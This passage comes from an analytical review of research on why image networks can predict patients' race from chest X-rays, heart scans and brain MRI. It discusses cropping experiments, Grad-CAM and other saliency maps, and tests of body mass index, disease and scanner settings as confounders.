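The Black volunteers had a higher average body mass index (28.6 against 26.9), so the researchers repeated the classification with groups matched for it and report that accuracy fell to 0.554. This figure is doubtful for whole images, where it would mean that build explains almost all of the 96 percent accuracy. The two groups overlap so much in body mass index that a guess based on it alone would be right only about 57 percent of the time, so matching for it should not lower accuracy that much. The figure is also identical to the one for cropped hearts, so it may refer to cropped images or be a mistake.

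The localization proved useful, because when the team trained segmentation programs on images cropped to the heart, the gap between Black and White volunteers shrank, though it did not disappear. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, then tested cropping under harder conditions, with 4,221 White and 15 Black people in the training set. Cropping improved the outlines for both groups and narrowed the gap, and showing the program the Black volunteers' scans more often during training narrowed it further. Because hospitals have no expert outline to crop by, the researchers also built a two-step version in which one network finds the heart and a second outlines it in the cropped image.

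The cropping result is better evidence that the surroundings of the heart matter than a classification score alone, because the researchers changed the input and a different program's errors changed with it. It doesn't show that the program had used race, because cropping also removes irrelevant tissue, which makes the task easier and may shrink any gap between racial groups. The models showed no statistically significant bias on 84 patients from a London hospital, though a sample of that size could miss a moderate bias.

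### Cropping X-rays for diagnosis

Sutariya and Petersen (2026) tried the same remedy on chest X-rays in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect diseases in 34,400 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which they prepared in four ways. The baseline used whole images. Masking blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs. Cropping cut the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs. CLAHE evened out the contrast in small tiles across the image and removed no region.

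To measure racial encoding, they then froze each disease network, trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations, and tested it on other patients from MIMIC-CXR (internal) and on CheXpert (external). This measures how much information about race a diagnostic network retains when it learns from altered images, not what the images contain or what a race classifier relies on. The figures are mean AUCs over five runs.

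| Preparation | Race, internal | Race, external | Diagnosis, internal | Diagnosis, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that simple cropping can reduce racial encoding without harming diagnosis. Their results on external data support this. Cropping lowered the AUC for race by 0.03 and barely affected diagnosis, while masking lowered that AUC further but made diagnosis noticeably worse. On patients from MIMIC-CXR itself, however, cropping did not change the AUC for race.

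A fall on CheXpert alone is odd if cropping removed information about race from the network. The final layer learned from MIMIC-CXR, and CheXpert was used only for testing, so the cues left after cropping may carry over less well from Boston to Stanford. A developer who trained a new final layer on Stanford patients might be able to predict race as accurately as before.

The effect is small compared with the collapse in the heart scans. Sutariya and Petersen describe the race signal in X-rays as diffuse, and note that counts of pixel brightness can predict race even though they discard every pixel's position. A rectangle around the lung area also keeps most of the chest, including the fat, muscle and bone in front of and behind the lungs. The baseline was low, perhaps because the researchers had already taken precautions such as using only frontal views and one image per patient.

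They also measured how much diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups. On CheXpert, the average difference was 0.078 for the baseline, 0.068 with cropping, 0.079 with masking and 0.071 with CLAHE. Masking barely changed the difference, although it reduced racial encoding the most. CLAHE narrowed the difference nearly as much as cropping did without changing the encoding. These changes are small and reported without error ranges, but they give little reason to expect that a network will diagnose different groups more equally if race is harder to read from it.

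## Heat maps of what the model looks at

A researcher has to choose which part of an X-ray to remove before measuring how much a model's performance drops without it. A saliency map, which is a heat map of the regions that influence the model's output, can suggest where to try. Banerjee and colleagues made saliency maps of their race-prediction models with a common method called Grad-CAM. They learned little from the maps, partly because of how they tested them but mostly because such maps are limited in what they can represent.

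### How Grad-CAM works

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, such as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. These networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Later layers combine the channels into more complex patterns on coarser grids. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer because the network discards information about position after it.

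The method starts by running the image through the network to get $y^c$, the score for class $c$ before the network converts it into a probability. It then works backwards to find the gradient of that score, which is how much $y^c$ would change if the activation $A^k_{ij}$ of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ positions in the grid gives each channel a single weight:

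$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern would raise the score. The map is the sum of all the channels, each multiplied by its weight, with negative totals set to zero (an operation called ReLU):

$$L^c_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Software then enlarges this small grid to the size of the image and colours it. Interpolation between the cells gives the map its smooth contours. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14. A ResNet-34 shrinks each side of the image 32-fold, so a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray becomes a 10 by 10 grid, with each cell covering a patch of chest about 4 centimetres wide. Each cell's activations also depend on an area much wider than the cell, so the cue may lie some distance from the highlighted spot.

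Setting negative totals to zero also discards evidence against the class. A map for "Black" shows which regions raised that score but not which lowered it.

### The maps of the race models

The five radiologists who saw no consistent pattern read maps of randomly chosen images of each type, including chest X-rays that the model had classified correctly and others it had got wrong. The team sorted the mammogram maps by breast density and still found no pattern. The readings were informal, and the preprint does not report how many maps the radiologists read or how well they agreed. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, counted where the strongest activation fell in their heart scans.

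Banerjee and colleagues then used a colour threshold to pick out the marked pixels on each MIMIC-CXR image, covered the smallest rectangle that contained all of them, and ran the original race network on the result. They write that the AUC fell slightly but stayed above 0.86. In their supplementary table, however, only the AUC for Asian patients is that high.

| Images | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
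| Intact | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Marked region covered | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In the published paper, Gichoya and colleagues report AUCs of at least 0.67 for the same kind of test and no longer call the decrease slight. They give no reason for the lower figure. They may have repeated the test on revised data, since the number of MIMIC-CXR patients fell from 65,079 to 53,073 between the two versions, but that alone would not explain so large a change.

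A fall from 0.94 to 0.79 is large. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the distance between the two averages shrinks from 2.2 standard deviations to 1.1. Removing the lungs had reduced the same network's performance by less. The maps may therefore have marked something the network relied on, even though Gichoya and colleagues describe saliency mapping as "non-contributory".

The test can't settle this, because two small marks in opposite corners of an X-ray would produce a rectangle that hides almost the whole chest. The preprint doesn't give the size of the rectangles or compare them with rectangles of the same size in random places. As in the other tests of a fixed network, some of the loss may also come from the images' unfamiliar appearance.

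Konate, Lebrat and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods*, set a stricter test for eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. The network had to be able to predict race from the marked region alone, and removing that region had to mislead the network. When the region covered 30 percent of the image, only RISE met both conditions. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the model's score changes, so a test that hides parts favours it. Its success still suggests that some regions matter more to the network, which the radiologists' reading had not shown. But it does not identify what in those regions conveys race, and Konate and colleagues warn that the network may sometimes use low-level image features.

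### Why a location may not identify the cue

Suppose that a network predicts race from the average brightness of the whole film, perhaps because exposure differs between groups. A single channel $A$ records the brightness of each cell, and the score is the average of the channel multiplied by a number $w$:

$$y = \frac{w}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A_{ij} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{w}{Z}A_{ij}\Big)$$

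Every position contributes equally to this score. Yet if $w$ is positive, the Grad-CAM map copies the X-ray's brightness, so it is hot over the spine and heart and cool over the lungs. A radiologist could easily conclude that the network relies on the heart. If $w$ is negative, so that a brighter film lowers the score, the map is blank.

Real networks combine hundreds of channels, but the problem is the same for any cue spread over the whole image, such as overall contrast or a faint grain. No location on the map can identify such a cue. The map may highlight areas where the relevant channels are strong, and these will vary with the patient's anatomy. This is plausible for race, since counts of pixel brightness alone can predict it.

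The radiologists found no consistent region, possibly because the cue is diffuse, the network uses different local cues in different patients, or the maps are inaccurate.

A heat map can also mark the right place without showing which feature the model uses there. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this with a photograph of a cat. Grad-CAM finds the cat easily, but its map is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat". Their solution, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the map by a finer one from guided backpropagation, and the result highlights the stripes, pointed ears and eyes. This is useful because people already know that tiger cats have stripes. If a map of a model that predicts race from chest X-rays marked the top of the chest, the network could be responding to the shape of the collarbones, the thickness of the soft tissue or the exposure. A finer map would give a radiologist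 no familiar feature to recognise.

### Testing the maps themselves

Guided Grad-CAM was one of the methods that later failed a well-known test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map meant to explain a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

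Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test because they changed substantially when the model's layers were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

Judging maps by eye was unreliable even for methods whose maps changed when the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of a network, and maps of a bird made with a method called integrated gradients still clearly showed a bird. Yet their correlation with the original maps had dropped to about zero once the signs of the values were taken into account. A map can look sensible because it follows the outlines of the image, regardless of what the network has learned.

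*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the ranking of methods but not the principle. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it, and their similarity then reflects the task as much as the method. The study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain backpropagation both passed on these tasks.

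Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks, so the race maps can't be dismissed as independent of the model. But a map that depends on the model can still misrepresent it, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concedes that the "correct" map is generally unknown.

Researchers can compare heat maps with experts' outlines for visible diseases, but not for race, which has no outline. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, made this comparison for seven methods. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the average overlap was 24 percent worse than a human benchmark, and that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes. These results are a reason for caution, but they don't separate errors in the maps from errors in the networks. An expert's outline shows where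 the disease is, which may not be where the network found its evidence. If a network detects pneumonia from a shortcut outside the lungs, an accurate map of that network will score badly.

Defenders of saliency maps can point to shortcuts that occupy a specific part of an image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, list text markers and chest drains among the known shortcuts in X-rays. When a map highlights a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray, anyone can see the problem. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging*, a review of brain-scan research, similarly argues that a map can reveal when a network for Alzheimer's disease gives more weight to skull thickness than it should.

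This defence holds for cues that are both local and recognisable. The cues to race in chest X-rays may be neither local nor recognisable, and the nine-patch test had already ruled out corner markers as the main explanation. Heat maps have also had some success in finding artificial cues, where the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

### Comparing the maps of several models

Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR, a method that tests whether a disease model uses the same regions as a model that predicts a patient attribute, such as sex. If the disease model has learned to use sex as a shortcut, its maps should resemble the sex model's more than the task itself would explain. The comparison doesn't require anyone to recognise what a map shows.

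The method needs three models. The test model predicts the disease and may use sex as a shortcut. The attribute model predicts sex. The baseline model also predicts the disease, but it learns from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, so this shortcut is less useful.

OSCAR makes a saliency map from each model for every test image, usually with Grad-CAM. It divides the image into regions, ranks them by their average value on the map, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one list of ranks per model. It then fits a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline's, does the same for the attribute model, and keeps what the lines fail to predict. The main result is the correlation between these two sets of leftovers, $e_{\text{test}}$ and $e_{\text{attr}}$, across the regions:

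$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(e_{\text{test}},\, e_{\text{attr}}\big)$$

This is a partial correlation. A value near 1 means that the test model and the attribute model give unusual weight, compared with the baseline, to the same regions. The correlation doesn't measure what share of the test model's decisions depends on sex. OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the correlation.

The disease in the chest X-ray experiment was pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Achara and colleagues deliberately created a shortcut by training the test model on 4,975 images of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without one, but only 25 images each of women without an effusion and men with one. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for an InceptionV3. It reached 0.97 for photographs of faces, where the shortcut linked blond hair to women, and 0.89 for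 brain scans, where it linked Alzheimer's disease to sex.

The researchers then weakened the shortcut by adding more of the rare combinations. On X-rays, the partial correlation moved towards zero. The simple correlation between the disease and sex models' rankings hardly changed, so a person comparing the maps side by side might have seen the same resemblance before and after. The network's activations also held nearly as much information about sex as before, since a simple classifier could predict sex from them with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the balanced one. OSCAR therefore seems to track how much a model uses an attribute better than a test of whether the model encodes it.

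Achara and colleagues recognise that the evidence about what a model uses is still correlational. Two models can rely on the same region for different reasons, and the baseline may contain shortcuts of its own. OSCAR also assumes that the images are aligned well enough for a region to cover the same anatomy in each patient.

OSCAR's finer maps contain less detail than they appear to. At the image size the researchers used, a ResNet-50's last grid is only 7 by 7, so the values for OSCAR's many small regions are mostly interpolated from 49 numbers. Neighbouring regions are therefore far from independent, so the significance test, which shuffles regions at random, probably makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

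Achara and colleagues tentatively interpret the X-ray maps as evidence that the cues for sex are diffuse. The maps from InceptionV3 looked more local than those from the ResNet-50, so the spread may partly reflect the network. None of these experiments tested race. Sex is also easier to identify than race in X-rays, because breast tissue casts a visible shadow. The brain scans are more comparable to the problem of race, since clinicians generally can't tell a patient's sex from them, but there is no independent way to check whether OSCAR marked the right regions.

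The best check on the maps was an intervention in which Achara and colleagues used them to give less weight to regions linked to the shortcut and more to regions linked to the task, without retraining the network. As a control, they moved the values on each map to the wrong places. The table gives the percentage accuracy for whichever combination of label and sex or gender the model classified worst.

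| Images | Network | No change | OSCAR map | Misplaced map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Faces | InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

On faces, the maps showed which regions mattered, but on X-rays they brought almost no improvement. Achara and colleagues suggest this is because an effusion doesn't always appear in the same place. The regions linked to effusion and to sex also overlapped in the X-rays, so reducing the weight of a shared region weakens the cues for both. In the photographs, the regions linked to hair colour and to gender were separate, so the researchers could suppress one and keep the other.

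## Testing body, disease and scanner as explanations

Researchers can guess what the networks detect instead of searching the image for it. The guess might be the patient's build, a disease or the scanner's settings. Hospitals record many of these variables, so researchers can test the guesses.

Write $R$ for the patient's race, $X$ for the image and $C$ for a recorded variable such as weight. If $C$ were the whole explanation, the image would add nothing about race for anyone who already knew $C$:

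$$P(R \mid X, C) = P(R \mid C)$$

In that case, no network could predict race from the image better than the best possible model predicts it from $C$ alone. A network should also do no better than chance among patients with the same value of $C$. Gichoya and colleagues checked both consequences for several variables.

### Predicting race from the records

Banerjee and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict race from body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) in 25,000 CheXpert patients, then tested it on 7,515 others. They also tried a model that used only whether the record contained a body mass index, in case hospitals weighed one group more often. For disease, they used the 14 yes-or-no labels that come with each chest X-ray, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. For mammograms, they used breast density, graded in four steps from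 fatty to extremely dense. The published paper added a model that combined age, sex, disease and build.

| Recorded variable | Patients | AUC from the record | AUC from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Whether body mass index is on record | CheXpert | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52 to 0.57 | 0.98 |
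| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 | 0.99 |

None of the recorded variables predicts nearly as well as the image. Age, sex, disease and build together give an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.99 for the image, and the gap is much larger than these figures suggest because AUC compresses differences near its maximum. By the bell-curve calculation used for the nine patches, an AUC of 0.65 corresponds to $z^2 = 0.15$ and an AUC of 0.99 to $z^2 = 5.4$. Matching the image would therefore take about 36 independent sets of variables, each as informative as this combined set.

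Gichoya and colleagues grant that many features together could be "partially responsible" for the networks' ability. The calculation suggests that the networks would need a great many features, or some much more informative than any in the study's records.

### Holding a variable fixed

The team also tested the networks within groups of similar patients. For body mass index, they trained a new network for each weight group on MIMIC-CXR and ran one fixed network on each group separately on the Emory X-rays. The AUCs are for Black patients.

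| | Underweight | Normal | Overweight | Obese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, retrained | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Emory, fixed | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If body mass index explained the results, all of these values would be near 0.5, apart from the little the network could gain from differences within each group. The Emory row is the better evidence because its network had already learned to predict race in its own way. That network did not need differences in body mass index between patients to predict race.

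The same happened with disease. The team trained and tested a network only on MIMIC-CXR images labelled "no finding", and its AUC for Black patients was 0.95, against 0.94 for the whole dataset. (The preprint swaps these two figures, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Within the four grades of breast density, the mammogram network's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 overall in the preprint.

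Banerjee and colleagues suspected that networks might detect the accumulated effects of a lifetime of worse health care and a harsher environment. If so, race should be easier to predict in older patients. They trained a network on five age groups and found no such trend. The AUC for Black patients was 0.95 under the age of 20, 0.91 from 20 to 40, and between 0.93 and 0.95 after that. This is evidence against an explanation based on damage that builds up over decades, but not against one based on differences that appear in childhood.

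### The unexplained 0.75

One result in the published paper suggests the opposite. Gichoya and colleagues' summary of experiments lists an AUC of 0.75 for a model trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an "equal disease distribution", and refers readers to the appendix. The main text never mentions this result. The preprint doesn't include the experiment, and the trade news article *Potential for racial bias in AI algorithms for radiology* reports that peer review had required additional experiments, so a reviewer probably requested it.

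At face value, the result is a serious problem for the claim that disease does not explain the networks' performance. The same type of network reached 0.94 on ordinary MIMIC-CXR data, so a fall to 0.75 removes about four fifths of the squared separation between the groups. No other test of a confounder produced so large a loss.

Disease is nevertheless an unlikely cause of the fall. The disease labels predict race with an AUC of at most 0.61, so they don't contain enough information to account for it. Restricting the data to patients with no finding also removes most differences in disease, and the network's performance did not drop, as it should have if disease were responsible for most of the signal.

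Balancing usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set could also explain the AUC of 0.75. Two of the team's other results, taken at face value, weaken this explanation, both here and for the low AUC of 0.66 that Jabbour and colleagues found in Michigan. The team's network for underweight patients reached 0.97 with 134 Black cases in training, and its network for patients under 20 reached 0.95 with 100. These high AUCs are fragile, because the test groups were also small and several images may have come from the same patient.

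The balancing could also have changed the mix of patients in some other way, or the network could have trained badly. The article gives neither the size of the balanced dataset nor the make-up of the test set, so the figure supports no firm conclusion. The article should still have commented on it, because the abstract states that the detection of race is "not due to proxies".

### What a recorded number leaves out

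The equation at the start of this section concerns the recorded variable, body mass index, but the network's input is an X-ray of the body. Two people of the same height and weight have the same body mass index even if one is muscular and the other is fat. An X-ray can partly distinguish them because muscle and fat absorb different amounts of radiation.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that one group has on average 1.5 standard deviations more muscle than another and 1.5 standard deviations less fat, that the two vary independently within each group, and that body mass index simply adds them up. The differences cancel, so body mass index predicts the group with an AUC of exactly 0.5. A network that sees muscle and fat separately can reach

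$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1.5}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1.5}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2}\right) = \Phi(1.5) \approx 0.93$$

Holding body mass index fixed would not help, because the groups would still differ in muscle and fat. Both tests would lead researchers to conclude that build played no role, even though it was the entire explanation.

The body mass index result does rule out something. Suppose that a single trait $T$ predicts race with an AUC of 0.98, and that body mass index differs between groups only because it correlates with $T$. An AUC of 0.98 means a gap of 2.90 standard deviations between the groups, and an AUC of 0.55 means a gap of 0.18. The correlation between body mass index and $T$ within each group would then be

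$$\rho = \frac{0.18}{2.90} \approx 0.06$$

So the trait can't be overall heaviness, or anything else that rises and falls with body mass index, unless some opposite difference hides it. It could still be fat distribution, trunk proportions or muscle density.

Disease labels have the same weakness. The label "enlarged heart" is either yes or no, while the X-ray shows the heart's size and outline. Two groups could have enlarged hearts equally often and still differ in average heart size. The "no finding" test has this problem too, because patients whose X-rays show nothing abnormal to a radiologist can still look different from one another.

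### Heart ultrasound and uneven groups

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, reached a more sceptical conclusion from echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained networks on videos from 99,909 Stanford patients and tested them on videos from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. Networks trained on Cedars-Sinai videos of the same view of the heart did worse still, at 0.54 to 0.60.

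To find out how much a confounder could contribute, the team built training sets in which race and sex were correlated. With a skew of 80 percent, 80 percent of the White patients were men and 80 percent of the others were women. The team did the same with age, divided at 65. As the skew varied, the AUC for race moved between 0.53 and 0.85. At the most extreme skew, it matched the AUC for sex or age, which suggests that the network was predicting sex or age instead of race. Skewing race, however, barely changed how well networks predicted sex or age.

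How much should this worry anyone who studies ordinary data? The effect of a sex imbalance is easy to work out. Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of men in two racial groups, and let $A$ be the AUC with which a network predicts sex. If the network knows nothing about race except what sex implies, its AUC for race is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{race}} = 0.5 + (p - q)(A - 0.5)$$

With a complete skew, $p - q = 1$ and the AUC for race equals the AUC for sex, as Duffy and colleagues found. This requires the same skew in the test set, although they describe skewing only the training set. On a balanced test set, a network that had learned to predict sex would score about 0.5 for race. In their real Cedars-Sinai data, 58.5 percent of White patients and 54.1 percent of Black patients were men. With $A = 0.84$, that imbalance produces an AUC of 0.515. When they matched the groups by sex, the effect was similarly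 small, and the AUC for White patients fell from 0.59 to 0.57.

The skewing experiment therefore shows that a network will use sex to predict race when this improves its predictions, but not that sex explains much in real hospital data. The sex imbalance is larger in MIMIC-CXR, where men account for 57 percent of the White training images and 42 percent of the Black ones, according to Banerjee and colleagues' breakdown. Even there, a perfect sex classifier would score only 0.57 when used to predict race.

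Duffy and colleagues make a better argument from their patients' diagnoses. At Cedars-Sinai, 41 percent of records for Black patients listed chronic kidney disease, compared with 25 percent for White patients, and heart failure and high blood pressure were also more common among Black patients. A model given only such diagnoses distinguished White patients from the rest with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks given one view of the heart. Many of these diseases change how the heart looks, so those networks could have predicted race at this level from signs of disease alone, although two models with similar AUCs may use different information.

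This explanation fits a weak signal, but not the one in chest X-rays, where the AUC is 0.98 and diagnoses alone give 0.61. Echocardiograms show little besides the heart, so their weak signal is also consistent with the heart MRI experiments by Lee and colleagues, whose network lost nearly all of its accuracy when they cropped the images to the heart. The echocardiogram videos were also only 112 by 112 pixels, so the low AUCs may partly reflect lost detail.

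### The same test on chest X-rays

*Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) adapted the skewing test to chest X-rays by changing the test patients and leaving the race network as it was. The network had been trained on CheXpert to separate White from non-White patients. The team tested it on groups from MIMIC-CXR in which $x$ percent of the White patients were women and $x$ percent of the non-White patients were men. At $x = 0$, every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman, and at $x = 100$ it was the reverse.

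Between these extremes, the AUC for race fell from about 0.93 to 0.87. When they did the same with age, divided at 40, it fell from 0.93 to 0.85. (The abstract also gives a drop of 0.07 to 0.08 for every 10 percent of skew, which does not fit the end points and is probably the total.)

The results of Bachina and colleagues suggest that networks do not predict race mainly by detecting confounders, although the paper concludes that they may. Another of their networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.99, so sex is easy to detect in these images. If the race network had relied mainly on sex, reversing the relationship between sex and race would have taken it from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong. Instead, its AUC fell by only 0.06. Sex and age contribute something to the network's score, but most of the signal comes from elsewhere.

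### Brightness without structure

All of these tests concern variables that someone thought to record. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) instead tested a property of the image itself. It replaced each X-ray with 255 numbers, which gave the percentage of pixels at each brightness level except pure black. These numbers do not record shapes or positions, so shuffling the pixels would leave them unchanged. The 298,827 images came from MIMIC-CXR and three American academic health centres.

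The best model trained on these lists distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77 on the pooled data, but that figure is probably too high. The same kind of model reached only 0.60 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.66 on the other hospitals together. About 18 percent of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40 percent of the others are of Black patients, so a model that could identify only an image's source would have an AUC for race of about 0.63. Brightness counts are well suited to identifying the source because the hospitals' images and the public ones were processed differently. Within single datasets, the best tree-based models reached 0.58 to 0.74, which is a fairer range.

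Brightness alone therefore carries a modest amount of information about race. X-rays of Black patients had on average more pixels in a dark range that includes skin, muscle and parts of the lung, and fewer in a bright range that includes bone and some organs. The same brightness in an X-ray can come from many combinations of tissue, so this difference doesn't establish a difference in body composition. Burns and colleagues point out that body build still affects the pixel counts, even though the counts don't preserve the image's structure. Gichoya and colleagues had found no signal (an AUC of 0.50) in average pixel thresholds for different tissues, so the information seems to lie in the detailed distribution of brightness.

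Brightness also depends on the machine. The tube voltage sets how easily the beam passes through the body, and the exposure sets how much radiation reaches the detector. Burns and colleagues repeated their tests on Emory images from one model of portable scanner, first without further restrictions, then with the voltage fixed at 120 kilovolts, the exposure kept within a narrow range, or both. The AUCs are for distinguishing Black from White patients.

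| Input | No restriction | Voltage fixed | Exposure limited | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness counts | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Full image | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Fixing the voltage made the counts more informative, possibly by removing variation unrelated to the patient. When the team also limited the data to male inpatients aged 60 to 80, the counts still gave 0.69. Networks given the full image predicted race almost perfectly under every restriction.

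Those networks predicted body mass index poorly, putting patients in the right category less than half the time. If they had predicted race by way of body mass index, they should have predicted body mass index at least as well as race. This agrees with the earlier regressions but has the same limit, because a network may capture build in ways that these categories don't.

### Scanner settings

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) seems to contradict this. In two widely used chest X-ray datasets, Lotter showed that technical parameters of image acquisition and processing influence the output of networks trained to predict race, and that this partly reflects biases in the original clinical data. He then corrected for the differences with a calibration method that does not use patients' demographics, which reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis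 bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines underdiagnosis as falsely calling a patient healthy.

Gichoya and colleagues had argued that scanning practice was not the explanation, because their networks worked across hospitals and when trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single site. They also noted that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert were scanned in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". The preprint did not include the word "presumably", but Lotter's result shows that the caution was justified, since a hospital can use the same machines for everyone and still use them differently for different patients.

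The direction of the X-ray beam is one example of how this can happen. The beam enters through the back in a posteroanterior (PA) X-ray and through the front in an anteroposterior (AP) one, which is usually used for patients too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, found that abnormalities were recorded more often in AP images. The odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high. If one racial group arrives at hospital sicker on average, its X-rays will more often be AP, and a network can pick up the difference. Beam direction is then both a technical setting and a sign of illness, so a study that holds it fixed also removes some of the difference in health.

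Lotter's findings are compatible with those of Burns and colleagues. Lotter claims only that scanner settings influence networks' predictions of race, and expects many factors to contribute. Burns and colleagues show that networks can predict race when three of the settings hardly vary. A network can rely partly on the settings when they are informative and still predict race very well without them.

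The settings' contribution would also barely show in an AUC this close to 1. Suppose that information about the body alone gives an AUC of 0.990, and that scanner settings independently give 0.75, which would be a strong cue by the standards of this section. Together they give

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2.326^2 + 0.674^2}\right) \approx 0.992$$

Removing the settings would then lower the AUC by 0.002, too little to show in results rounded to two decimals. The constant AUC of 0.99 therefore rules out the settings as the main source of the signal in those Emory images, but not the kind of influence that Lotter found. The two studies also examined different factors. Burns and colleagues restricted the machine, voltage and exposure, but not the beam direction or the later processing of the image.

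A small influence on the score can still matter in the clinic. A diagnostic program typically flags a patient when the score exceeds a threshold. If a technical setting that is more common among Black patients slightly lowers their scores, the program will miss more of those who are ill, whether or not it detects race. This may be why correcting for technical parameters helped.

*RadDiff* (2026) cites Lotter and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders, which is a stronger claim than Lotter's results support. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the results from full images with fixed settings.

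### Separating anatomy from contrast

Restricting the data is a crude way to remove the scanner's influence, because it works only for recorded settings and leaves fewer images to study. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, tried to split each scan into anatomy and contrast, which is how bright each tissue looks compared with the others. The scanner's settings determine the contrast, so one brain can look quite different on two machines.

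The team captured contrast with a network trained to match each scan with the settings stored alongside it. This network turns a scan into 512 numbers that reflect how the machine produced it. They captured anatomy with a second network that redraws the scan in a standard style. Training penalises this network when the same patch of anatomy comes out differently in scans made with different settings. They then trained separate models to predict whether participants were Black or White from the whole scan, the redrawn anatomy or the contrast numbers.

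They used three public collections: OASIS-3 and ADNI, whose participants are mostly elderly, and the Human Connectome Project (HCP), whose participants are about 23 to 36 years old. Each figure is a balanced accuracy, which averages the share of Black participants and the share of White participants that a model classified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | Whole scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
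|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | OASIS-3 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| HCP | HCP | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| OASIS-3 | ADNI | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| OASIS-3 | HCP | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
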